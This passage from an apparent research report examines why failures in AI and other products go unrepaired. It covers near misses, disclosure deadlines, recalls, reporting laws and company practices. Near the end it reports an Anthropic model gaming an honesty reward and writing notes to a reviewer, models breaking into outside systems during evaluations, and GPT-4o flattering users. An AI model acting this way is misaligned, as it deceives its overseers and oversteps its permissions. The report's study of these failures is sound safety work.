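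Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect people's own choices. In one experiment, everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt the danger was lower, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association, whereas estimating a probability involves following rules.

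People can reasonably feel safer after a hazard has caused no harm, but a near miss is also evidence of how often the hazard arises. Suppose engineers expect a fault once in 1,000 trips and, knowing nothing about its effects, assume that it causes harm half the time. They would expect one harmful event in 2,000 trips. They then see the fault ten times in 1,000 trips, with no harm. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate probabilities from a few cases, now gives a one in 12 chance that the next fault will cause harm. But the fault is occurring once in 100 trips, so the engineers should expect one harmful event in 1,200 trips. Their estimate of the risk should rise by two thirds, even though none of the faults caused harm.

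A short run of good outcomes is weak evidence about rare disasters, as with the absence of collisions in Waymo's school-bus case. Before Challenger was lost, 24 shuttle flights had returned safely. If each had carried a one in ten chance of disaster, the chance of all 24 returning safely would still have been 8%.

### How well the near-miss effect holds up

The same team found the effect again with hurricanes. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that information about near misses can lower people's perception of a risk when it should not. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that people who had experienced a near miss chose less insurance, and sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters responded this way as well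 as the general public, so expertise may offer little protection against the effect.

However, some near misses make people more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) covers both effects. A hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city may convince residents that they are safe, but one that leaves visible damage may remind them that they are vulnerable.

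A later pair of experiments, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), supports this distinction. People who were told about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard nothing, or who heard about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. The first group was about as willing to take risks in general as other people, but more optimistic.

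Most of these results come from one team and from hypothetical scenarios. Kirshner (2021), working independently, reports four studies in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* and attributes the risky choices instead to base-rate neglect, in which people focus on the details of one case and ignore how often such cases go wrong. This may be compatible with Dillon and Tinsley's account, since a vivid lucky escape could both reassure people and distract them from the overall odds.

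Evidence from a real hurricane is harder to interpret. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone areas of Florida as the storm approached in 2019. Dorian did not make landfall in the state. A few months later, 255 of the same households answered a second survey and reported less worry about flooding than during the threat. But we would expect people to worry less once a storm had gone, whether or not they drew the wrong lesson from it. The survey would have needed a similar group of people who had not experienced the near miss to separate the two explanations.

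### When near misses teach airlines something

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, used records from 1990 to 2007 to study whether US airlines learned from accidents and near misses. The study covered 64 airlines (*Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says*, 2016). The researchers used a statistical model that compared each airline with itself over time, so permanent differences between airlines could not explain the results. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses with an obvious danger, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings.

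Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learned from near misses when the event belonged to a recognised category known to have caused accidents before. They did not improve after near misses that seemed benign, such as problems with cockpit displays, poor handling of an aircraft as it slowed down after landing, and false alarms. This may help explain why OpenAI overruled the testers who thought its GPT-4o update felt slightly off, since their unease did not match any failure that the company's release tests measured.

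The crash of Southwest Flight 1455 shows how a risky practice can become routine. On 5 March 2000, the plane went through a blast fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, California. Its pilots had made a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk", which had worked before even though the runway was fairly short for a Boeing 737. Investigators concluded that the accident probably would not have happened on a longer runway. The earlier landings had shown only that the approach could work, but they may have made it seem safe.

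Madsen thinks airlines should report and investigate more apparently benign events. This would be expensive, since crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights, according to research he cites. The airline study does not show that investigating these events would have prevented accidents. Some of the events may contain little useful information, in which case airlines were right to spend their time elsewhere. Reporting habits also complicate the comparison, because an airline that starts taking safety more seriously may record more near misses while becoming safer.

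Near-miss counts can also be hard to interpret. In one month of Georgetown University data, aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times in Atlanta and six times in Minneapolis. The university describes such conditions as 31% more common in Atlanta, but its figures work out at a slightly lower rate there, with 8.3 events per 100,000 aircraft interactions compared with 9.3 in Minneapolis. Memphis had only five events but the highest rate of the four airports covered, at 30 per 100,000. Madsen and colleagues also ask whether a high rate indicates danger or skill at keeping aircraft close together without trouble.

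Managers seem to influence what staff count as a near miss. According to ScienceBlog's account of a study of anomalies on NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010, NASA was more likely to recognise near misses, and less likely to treat them as successes, when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. This suggests that people's tendency to discount near misses can change, although the leaders' emphasis may not have been the cause, since they may have changed other things at the same time.

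### What people who build AI report

Developers who build products on other organisations' AI models often complain that they lack resources. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 16 of them and a later survey of 86 practitioners. The table shows six of the survey's 11 obstacles to preventing failures.

| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it, of 16 | Average agreement in the survey, from 1 to 5 |
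|---|---|---|
| Too little time or money | 6 | 4.00 |
| Too few staff | 5 | 4.26 |
| Inadequate tests and benchmarks | 6 | 4.09 |
| Inadequate monitoring systems | 2 | 4.20 |
| Poor documentation | 4 | 4.26 |
| Gaps in technical knowledge | 3 | 4.21 |

Only two interviewees mentioned inadequate monitoring systems, but survey respondents agreed that these were a problem when asked. They agreed about almost every obstacle, though, and 10 of the 11 scored between 4.00 and 4.26, a range too narrow to show which matters most.

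Of the eight practices in the survey of developers, collecting users' feedback about failures scored lowest, at 2.86 out of 4. Half of the interviewees relied on other companies to take measures against failures. Developers who rarely ask users about failures and expect the model's supplier to prevent them may never receive any warnings to discount.

Gao and colleagues also compared developers' concerns with 874 entries in the AI Incident Database. Survey respondents rated irresponsible or unintended use as the least important concern, although it featured in 30.9% of the incidents. They were much more concerned about the data used to adapt a model, which featured in 7.6%. This does not prove that their priorities were wrong, because the public can see when someone misuses a product, but faulty training data may cause harm without anyone outside the company identifying it as the cause.

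Earlier research looked more at organisational priorities. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ali and colleagues, who interviewed 25 people trying to put AI ethics into practice inside technology companies. They described unstable teams, low priority for ethical concerns, and a gap between companies' principles and what they did. Gao and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Wong of how user experience designers tried to change the values their companies promoted. Staff in such positions may recognise a warning and still lack the authority to act on it, as happened at Facebook.

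### What interviews can establish about motives

Interviews are good for finding obstacles that a survey's designers didn't anticipate, but they are weaker evidence of why someone ignored a particular warning. A developer may blame lack of time because that is easier to admit than having thought the problem unimportant. People may also be unaware of their reasons. In Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, a near miss could make participants feel safer without changing their estimate of the probability of failure. If asked to explain their choice, they might not have mentioned the near miss.

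It is also hard to generalise from the people who agree to be interviewed. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 Hugging Face users and interviewed 13 of them, along with five developers from their own professional network. They excluded two interviews that were not useful. Only two of the remaining 16 interviewees worked on safety-critical systems. These interviews cannot show how common a motive is, and they reveal little about staff at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train their own models.

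Records written at the time are better evidence of motives than later accounts, especially if they include cases that ended well. Vaughan could read NASA's reasons for accepting each O-ring anomaly, and Meta's internal messages contain objections that executives might not repeat in an interview. A researcher studying an AI company could select reports that staff had closed as unimportant, some of which later proved serious, and compare the written reasons for closing them, using interviews to fill gaps in the records. This comparison would show whether staff had worse reasons for dismissing the serious reports than the harmless ones, which neither Turner's method nor a general survey can do.

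### Frequent releases and millions of reports

Vaughan's theory probably applies well to AI products, because frequent releases give a company many opportunities to accept slightly worse behaviour. NASA had completed only 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster. A company that updates its software every week makes as many release decisions in less than six months. If it requires each version to score within 3% of the previous one, ten successive drops of 2% would all pass, although together they would lower the score by 18%. If the company compared every version with the original instead, it would notice the decline at the second drop.

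Turner's point about neglected complaints needs more adjustment. If a company receives a million reports a month and each takes one minute to read, reading them all would take about 100 full-time staff. In practice, software has to sort most of them, so no person decides to dismiss any particular complaint. The biases Turner described can still affect how someone chooses the categories and sets the threshold for investigation. A poorly chosen threshold could lead the company to ignore thousands of reports of the same failure, even if every employee would have taken any one of them seriously.

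The large number of complaints also gives AI companies an advantage that Turner and Vaughan did not have. A company can keep the complaints that came to nothing and compare them with those that preceded a confirmed failure. It could then estimate how much more likely a failure is after a given kind of warning, instead of relying on impressions of a few memorable failures.

The near-miss experiments apply most directly to the small groups that decide whether to release or withdraw a product. A fault that has caused no known harm may reassure such a group, much as similar faults reassured NASA's managers. That reassurance can be justified with enough data. If a company checked 10,000 independent instances of a fault and found no harm, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate of harm was below three in 10,000.

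That calculation works only if the company would have found out about any harm. Waymo's sensors usually show whether a car hit someone. OpenAI may never learn what a user did after ChatGPT praised their decision to stop taking medication, so in its records a conversation that did serious harm can look the same as one that did none.

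## Whether disclosure deadlines and reporting duties speed up repair

A company that has recognised a failure may still benefit from not fixing it. Researchers outside AI have studied what changes this incentive, mostly by measuring how quickly software vendors patch security flaws and manufacturers recall faulty products. Lawmakers have begun to set deadlines for AI failures, but mostly for reporting them to a regulator rather than correcting them.

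### Why a company might wait

In a simple model, fixing a fault now instead of later costs a company an extra amount c, which can include overtime, a disrupted release schedule and lost revenue. Waiting causes expected harm h, and the company will bear a share s of it, for example through refunds, lawsuits or lost customers. The company fixes the fault now if c is less than s × h. Society as a whole gains from an immediate fix whenever c is less than h, so a company that bears only a small share of the harm will often wait too long.

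Suppose a fault does $100,000 of harm a week, of which the company bears 10%, and the next scheduled release is 20 weeks away. Fixing it immediately would cost an extra $500,000, and fixing it in eight weeks an extra $300,000. The table shows what each choice would cost the company, including its share of the harm, under different kinds of outside pressure.

| Pressure | Fix now | Fix in week 8 | Wait until week 20 | Cheapest |
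|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $380,000 | $200,000 | Wait |
| Publicity raises the company's share to 30% | $500,000 | $540,000 | $600,000 | Fix now |
| Victims also have a one in four chance of full compensation | $500,000 | $580,000 | $700,000 | Fix now |
| A researcher will publish the flaw after week 8, and attacks will then raise the harm to $1 million a week | $500,000 | $380,000 | $1,280,000 | Fix in week 8 |

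Without pressure, the company waits and saves $300,000, while other people bear $1.8 million of harm. Liability can change this only if victims know who harmed them. If only one victim in ten could trace the harm to the company, waiting would cost it $250,000 and would again be the cheapest choice. Users of chatbots and recommender systems often can't trace harm to its source. A disclosure deadline doesn't depend on victims tracing the harm, but it gives the company a reason to finish by the deadline rather than as soon as possible.

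### Public disclosure and software patches

The best evidence that outside pressure speeds up repair comes from software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that disclosing a flaw made vendors 137% more likely to patch it, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. If the chance of a patch were the same every day, these figures would mean the average wait fell from about 50 days to 21. A later version appeared in a journal in 2010.

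A fair estimate of how public disclosure affects repair time has to compare flaws of similar severity. The Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted the study's data for 2001 to 2003 and found that publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than flaws known only to the vendor, probably because people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors dealt with those first.

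The blog tried to do so and concluded that vendors took 35% longer to patch privately disclosed flaws, with a larger difference for minor flaws than for severe ones. But it seems to have misread its own results. Its statistical model estimates how likely a vendor is to release a patch on any given day, so the positive figure for private disclosure should mean faster patching. The blog is therefore weak support for Arora and colleagues' estimate, which rests on their own analysis of data now more than 20 years old.

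### Google's 90-day deadline

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used products, including Google's own. It reports each flaw privately to the vendor and normally publishes the details after about 90 days. Willis (2020) says some fixes were taking more than six months when the team started in 2014. By July 2019 it had reported 1,585 flaws, and vendors had missed the final deadline for 66 of them, or 4% (Slashdot's *95.8% of All Bug Reports Are Fixed Before Deadline Expires*).

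Vendors also seem to have become faster. Schoen (2022) found that the average fix time fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. But about two thirds of the fall came from a mixed group of vendors outside the four with the most reports, and Schoen acknowledges that the fall may reflect a change in which products the team studied. Vendors may also respond faster to Project Zero than to other researchers because its reports are reliable. The figures show that vendors can usually meet a 90-day deadline, but without a comparison group they can't show how much time the deadline saves.

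The record for 2026 is less impressive. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 46 reports from that year that were at least 90 days old on 3 November. Vendors had closed 37 of them within 90 days and three slightly late, and six were still open. Five of those six concerned Google's Android or Pixel products, and two had been open for 231 days. The threat of publication evidently doesn't guarantee a quick repair, even when Google is threatening to publish flaws in its own products.

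The timing of the closed reports suggests that vendors work towards the deadline. Of the 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had closed by then, including some less than 90 days old, 15 took between 70 and 89 days. Fixed monthly releases could explain part of this.

A finished patch may not protect anyone immediately. Willis (2025) describes a delay between a supplier fixing a component, such as the software for a graphics chip, and the phone's seller including that fix in an update. For 46 of the 57 closed reports, Project Zero did not know when the fix first reached a user's device. Products built on downloaded AI models can have the same problem.

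### Help for attackers and hasty patches

Publishing an unfixed flaw gives attackers information they may not have had. In the example above, a company that meets the deadline prevents $1.2 million of harm at an extra cost of $300,000, for a net gain of $900,000. If it misses the deadline and still takes 20 weeks, publication adds $10.8 million of harm. On those numbers, setting a deadline does more good than harm only if companies miss it less than about 8% of the time.

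Publication adds less harm if attackers would have found the flaw anyway. If it only doubles the weekly harm, the deadline is worthwhile as long as companies miss it less than about 43% of the time. But the deadline also gives the company less financial reason to fix the flaw on time. Meeting it would cost the company $380,000, while waiting until week 20 would cost $320,000, so the deadline would have to work through fear of embarrassment instead.

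Project Zero believes that AI has made keeping flaws secret much less useful. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that attackers with language models can find the same flaws sooner and work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The team had already found that attackers were sometimes exploiting a flaw before its researchers discovered it. On 13 November 2026 it therefore began publishing every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The limit is now 90 days and will fall to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

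Many vendors would miss the new limits at their current pace. Of the 57 reports closed in 2026, 21 took more than 60 days and 38 took more than 30. Vendors warned the team that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also feared that a short deadline would make them fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more severe ones, and that companies unable to meet it would stop trying. These are good reasons to introduce the change gradually, as the team is doing.

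Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows only seven days for a fix if attackers are already using a flaw, but it permits exceptions when publication would probably cause widespread harm that a delay would help prevent. The team has granted five exceptions in 12 years, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

Neither Schoen's figures nor the 2026 list includes the number of patches that failed, so it is harder to say whether deadlines produce bad patches. Schoen did find that, for 75 flaws in open-source web browsers, developers took an average of 9 days to make a patch public in the code and another 37 to release it to users. A shorter deadline could therefore speed up the release without rushing the programmers who write the patch, although the wait before release may include testing that would be risky to cut.

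The new policy should also discourage superficial fixes. Under the old one, a vendor that patched in time could get 30 more days before publication, so it had a reason to declare a flaw fixed. Silvanovich says that the team and the vendor often needed several messages to agree on whether a fix was complete. Now the details come out on the same day regardless, and outsiders can use them to test the patch.

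### How long manufacturers take to recall products

A software vendor can release a patch without admitting much, but a recall is public and can hurt sales. Medical companies can take a long time to recall a product even after they learn that it has a dangerous defect. University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows* describes a study of 4,271 recalls by 92 companies between 2002 and 2013. Companies with women on their boards recalled products with severe defects 28 days sooner than companies with all-male boards, a 35% reduction, which implies that companies with all-male boards took about 80 days. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* explains that the researchers counted from the day a company first learned of a defect.

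The study shows that companies regulated by the same agency can differ by weeks in how fast they act on a severe defect. It does not prove that appointing a woman to a board would speed up recalls, because companies with mixed boards may differ in other ways.

Much less is known about timing in the car industry, partly because NHTSA has not collected the dates in a usable form. *The Recall Decision Exposed* therefore takes its dates from the written accounts of 2,120 recalls by 27 manufacturers. It reports that a senior NHTSA official said the agency did not have such data in a form it could analyse. If so, the agency could not easily have identified which manufacturers were habitually slow.

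Mao, Dong and Lee (2022), in *Before It's Too Late*, modelled a manufacturer that chooses both how hard to investigate a defect and when to recall the product. They found support for the model in car industry data. A profit-maximising company is more likely to consider delaying a recall if it notices the defect early, if its profit margin is high relative to the cost of the recall, and if media coverage of the recall would hurt sales. Such a company also investigates less, especially when the defect is likely to require a recall. Apparent slowness in detecting defects can therefore result from the incentive barrier.

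Publicity can therefore either speed up a correction or delay it, because a company can be hurt by coverage of the fault if it waits and by coverage of the recall if it acts. Some carmakers appear to time their recalls to limit the damage to their share price, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*. Carlist.my's *Study Shows Manufacturers Delay Recalls Until They Can Do It Together* reports that the fall in share price differed by as much as 67% between the first company to announce in a cluster of recalls and those that followed. Toyota was an exception to the pattern of waiting for others.

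About 73% of car recalls over 48 years fell into such clusters, according to MotorBiscuit's *Car Companies Might Intentionally Report Recalls Late to Help Stock Prices*. The clustering is weaker evidence of deliberate delay than the difference in share prices, because carmakers share suppliers and may discover the same faulty part at about the same time, and some clusters would arise by chance. The difference in share prices gives companies a clear reason not to announce a recall first. A disclosure deadline removes that reason, since the bad publicity arrives on the same day whether or not the company has acted.

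Regulators can be slow too. A federal audit of 35 NHTSA investigations from 2018 to 2021 found that 33 had missed the agency's own time targets (Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA on Deadline Failures*). Preliminary evaluations were supposed to take 120 days but took 617 on average. If a company waits for the regulator to decide whether a fault needs a recall, requiring earlier reports may only lengthen the regulator's queue.

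### What AI companies have to report

Makers of driverless cars are subject to ordinary vehicle rules. According to NHTSA's *Recalls Data*, a manufacturer must notify the agency within five business days of determining that a product has a safety defect. This could reward a company for delaying the determination. *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, a guide by the law firm Honigman, says the five days run from when the manufacturer knew or should have known of the defect, which reduces the advantage of not investigating. Even so, Waymo ordered its school-bus fix 33 days before its board decided on a recall.

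A separate NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, so the agency gets this information even if a company does not admit a defect. The order does not require companies to report a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, because that is not a crash.

Sidhu and colleagues compare the main laws that apply to other AI systems. The table sets them beside the rule for vehicle defects.

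| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline to report | Does it cover events without harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle defects | A safety defect or a breach of federal safety standards | 5 business days | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Mostly no |
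| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only for deception |

The European deadlines do not yet apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

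California's law applies to developers of the most advanced models. Its clause on deception covers a model that tricks its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. It excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version of the act would have required far greater harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage.

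In December 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month under a voluntary White House accord. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies do not have to repair anything by either date, but if the standards require it, auditors could examine how long known faults go unrepaired.

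### Near misses and small repeated failures

Reporting laws that apply only after serious harm will miss most early warning signs. None of the chatbot failures in the companies' post-mortems clearly met California's definition, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police would not have met the European one unless it had led to serious harm or a breach of someone's rights. A failure may happen many times without consequences before it qualifies. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for this.

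These laws can also miss small harms spread over many people. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 people bad medical advice and each of them is mildly ill for a day. Together they lose more than 27 years of healthy life, but no single case is a serious harm to health. Read literally, Article 73 might never require a report, however often the chatbot repeated the advice.

Some researchers want companies to report all incidents and near misses, but a popular chatbot could produce more of these than a regulator would have time to read about. A more practical rule would require one report for each failure pattern once the number of known instances passed a threshold, with regular updates to the count. The law would then have to define when two events belong to the same pattern, which Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's unsolved problems.

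Reporting a fault also doesn't mean that the company has corrected it. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Recalls Report* (2026) shows that manufacturers had a final remedy ready within 60 days of filing for 79% of vehicle recalls. Those recalls covered only 53% of the vehicles, so larger recalls tended to wait longer. Manufacturers must notify owners within 60 days, but if no remedy is ready by then, they can send an interim notice and a second one when the remedy is ready. They can therefore meet these deadlines while faulty vehicles are still on the road.

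A duty to report can still speed up repair indirectly by making delay riskier, since a regulator that knows about a fault can ask why it persists. It can also slow repair, because a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to look less carefully, as in the model by Mao and colleagues. The AI laws are too new to show which effect is stronger. A rule that also penalised companies for failing to look, like the "should have known" standard for cars, would reduce the risk of less careful searching.

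### FLARE-AI and coordinated disclosure

Most of these laws put the duty to report on the company, but outsiders find many AI flaws first and may not know where to report them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53, but most forms asked only for the model's name in a fixed field. Developers told the researchers they also need the model's version, how the user accessed it and the user's location.

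Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models usually has to fill in a different form for each company. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Even when a professional body coordinates disclosure, companies can be told at different times. The CERT Coordination Center told OpenAI about a jailbreak affecting several chatbots 33 days before it told X.

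FLARE-AI is an open-source form intended to replace this repeated work with a single report. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions appear next. If the flaw involves abuse material, the form directs the person to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal.

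Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. The software then produces a report in a standard format that computers can read, suggests developers, security agencies and databases that should receive it, and sends it to the ones the reporter chooses. It does not store reports by default, so there is no central list of unfixed flaws for an attacker to steal. The reporter can also download the report and send it personally.

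Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, nine of them from AI developers, and several organisations have committed to receive reports. In trial sessions, security researchers used early versions of the reporting form to report real flaws they had found before. Some of the terms confused them, and they wanted to be able to answer "unknown", so the team changed the form. This is useful evidence about the form's design, but the team has not yet measured whether the form increases the number of reports, speeds up triage or leads to faster repairs.

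FLARE-AI would probably help most when a flaw affects many companies and the person who found it has little time. It could also lengthen developers' queues by making reports easier to send, although the standard format should make it easier for software to merge duplicates. Developers can still ignore a complete, well-organised report, because the form sets no deadline for a reply or a fix.

A fixed deadline for publishing exactly how to exploit a flaw would suit some AI flaws better than others. A 90-day limit seems reasonable for a bug that exposes one user's conversations to another, because engineers can fix it and check that the leak has stopped. But a developer may be unable to block every version of a jailbreak in that time. If a version that still works can get a model to help with a biological weapon, publishing it could do far more harm than the delay the deadline was meant to shorten.

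Project Zero has a milder measure that would suit such cases. Since July 2025, it has published the vendor, product and date of each report soon after sending it, without describing the flaw. A public list of serious jailbreak reports could include the same details, along with the date of the developer's first reply and the result of each later test. Attackers would learn little from the list, but customers and regulators could see if a developer had left a report unanswered for 200 days.

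## Company practices that shorten the delay

A company can shorten the delay without waiting for a regulator or a researcher to set a deadline. The table lists 15 practices, ordered by the stage they affect, and grades the evidence for each. "Measured" means someone has compared results with and without the practice. "Plausible" means real cases suggest it helps, and "recommended" means the support for it is mainly argument or companies' promises.

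| Stage | Practice | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Continuous quality tests on live traffic | Plausible |
| Detection | Human review of sampled output | Plausible |
| Detection | Channels for outsiders' reports | Plausible |
| Triage | Grouping reports by pattern | Plausible |
| Triage | A named owner | Plausible |
| Triage | Repetition raises priority | Recommended |
| Decision | Stop criteria set before launch | Recommended |
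| Decision | A safety body that can order a fix outside the release schedule | Plausible |
| Decision | Separating that power from growth targets | Recommended |
| Repair | Staged release | Recommended |
| Repair | Rollback | Plausible |
| Repair | Interim restrictions | Plausible |
| Repair | Rapid-response defences against jailbreaks | Measured |
| Verification | Turning each incident into a permanent test | Plausible |
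| Verification | Counting recurrences after the fix | Recommended |

Only rapid-response defences have a measured effect, largely because researchers can test them against a stored set of attacks. Researchers can't observe how the same company would have done over the same period with a different safety committee, so a lower grade is not evidence that a practice fails.

### Finding failures sooner

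Testing a model before release cannot reveal a fault in the servers that later run it. After its infrastructure bugs of 2025, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use. According to a copy of its post-mortem, the company had no clear way to connect users' complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately suspect a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers. A dated list of changes next to a daily count of complaints might have helped. The best broader evidence for monitoring comes from Microsoft, where engineers resolved incidents faster when a monitor had detected them. However, this may be because monitors catch the easier faults.

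Software or staff can also review a random sample of real conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong in the same way, a daily sample of 6,000 will contain about six examples. A fault that affects one conversation in a million would appear about once every 167 days. Random sampling therefore suits common failures, and a company has to check all its traffic to find rare, severe ones. This can be practical if most of the checking takes little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a small model screens every exchange and passes about 10% to a larger, more accurate one.

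People can notice faults that nobody has written a test for. In the personal assistant that Wu studied, a person reading the output found about 70% of the silent failures. But reviewing only samples can leave large gaps. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally used software to review only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. During some of these evaluations, its models had broken into outside computer systems. Anthropic has since added software that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person.

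Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the Claude Code failures of 2026. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems because users sent reports through the tool's feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. A complaint that Claude "feels worse" would have helped much less, so a reporting channel should record the version and settings automatically.

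### Getting reports to someone who can act

Grouping similar events lets staff investigate a pattern once instead of reading each event separately. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, does this for its guardrail, a small model that screens a chatbot's conversations. Software picks out conversations unlike those the guardrail was trained on, groups similar ones, and sends a group to staff once it contains at least 30 conversations. Staff then judge whether the group represents a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise.

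Such a threshold spares staff from reviewing thousands of one-off oddities, but it also delays the investigation of recurring faults. If the 30 were complaints and one in 50 affected users complained, about 1,500 people would have encountered the fault before anyone looked at it. A sensible rule would have someone review any report of serious harm immediately and apply the threshold only to minor events.

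Repetition should also raise a fault's priority. Microsoft's engineers rated each ticket by its own impact, and minor tickets stayed open longest. The tenth report of a minor fault might instead move it up one level, and the hundredth another. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) describes a related rule at Google, which ranks follow-up work by the risk that the incident will recur if nobody does the work. The paper does not test whether this rule gets recurring faults fixed sooner.

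Lunney and colleagues, who worked at Google, also warn that the surest way to leave an action unfinished is to give it no owner. They recommend naming an owner at once, even if that person's main task is to find someone better placed to do the work. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of research, recommends labelling resolved cases so that engineers can search and count them. A new owner can then quickly check whether the fault has happened before.

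### Deciding before the pressure arrives

OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update after weighing its testers' unease against good test results. A stop criterion would have settled beforehand how much that unease should count. For example, if two of eight testers independently objected to a model's manner, the launch could wait until someone had built a test for the problem. OpenAI later promised to let such objections block a launch but set no threshold, so people who want to launch can still argue each time that the evidence is too weak.

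A company can also set criteria for returning to normal operations. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before going back, and most had done so by early summer. Waymo might have benefited from a stricter test before it resumed freeway service in June 2026, since its cars entered closed lanes again that autumn. It could, for instance, have required its cars to handle a set number of construction zones correctly with a safety driver on board.

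Someone must also have the authority to order a fix between scheduled releases. Waymo's Field Safety Committee ordered one for the school-bus fault, and every car had the update 18 days later. This suggests that such a committee can speed up a repair once it has the evidence, although Waymo has not said when the next scheduled release would have come.

A safety body may have little influence if its decisions need approval from people whom the company rewards for growth. At Facebook, Zuckerberg would not launch one proposed fix if it materially lowered an engagement metric. A company could let the safety body act first and require the product team to appeal, and it could avoid tying the pay of the body's members to how much people use the product. The evidence comes mainly from cases like Facebook's, which show the problem but don't test this solution.

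### Repairing in steps

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic now promises soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before wider release, for any change that might make Claude Code less capable. Starting with 1% of users cuts both the number of people exposed and the number of complaints by 99%. With a million conversations a day, a fault in one conversation in 1,000 would appear ten times a day in the early group. If one affected user in 50 complained, the company would receive one complaint every five days.

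A staged release works best if the company tests the early version instead of waiting for complaints. OpenAI has promised an "alpha" phase for some models, in which volunteers try a model before launch and comment on it. But volunteers may be unusually fond of the product, and people who like a flattering model may not report the flattery.

OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. A company can also roll back a model during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also adding too many caveats to raise a score meant to reward honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier copy. This was probably much easier than correcting the behaviour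 after release, but someone had to notice it early.

If a company has no sound version to restore, it can restrict the system while engineers write a fix, as Waymo did after one of its cars drove into floodwater. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after the break-ins. It also suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks while it built a monitor for them.

### Rapid-response defences

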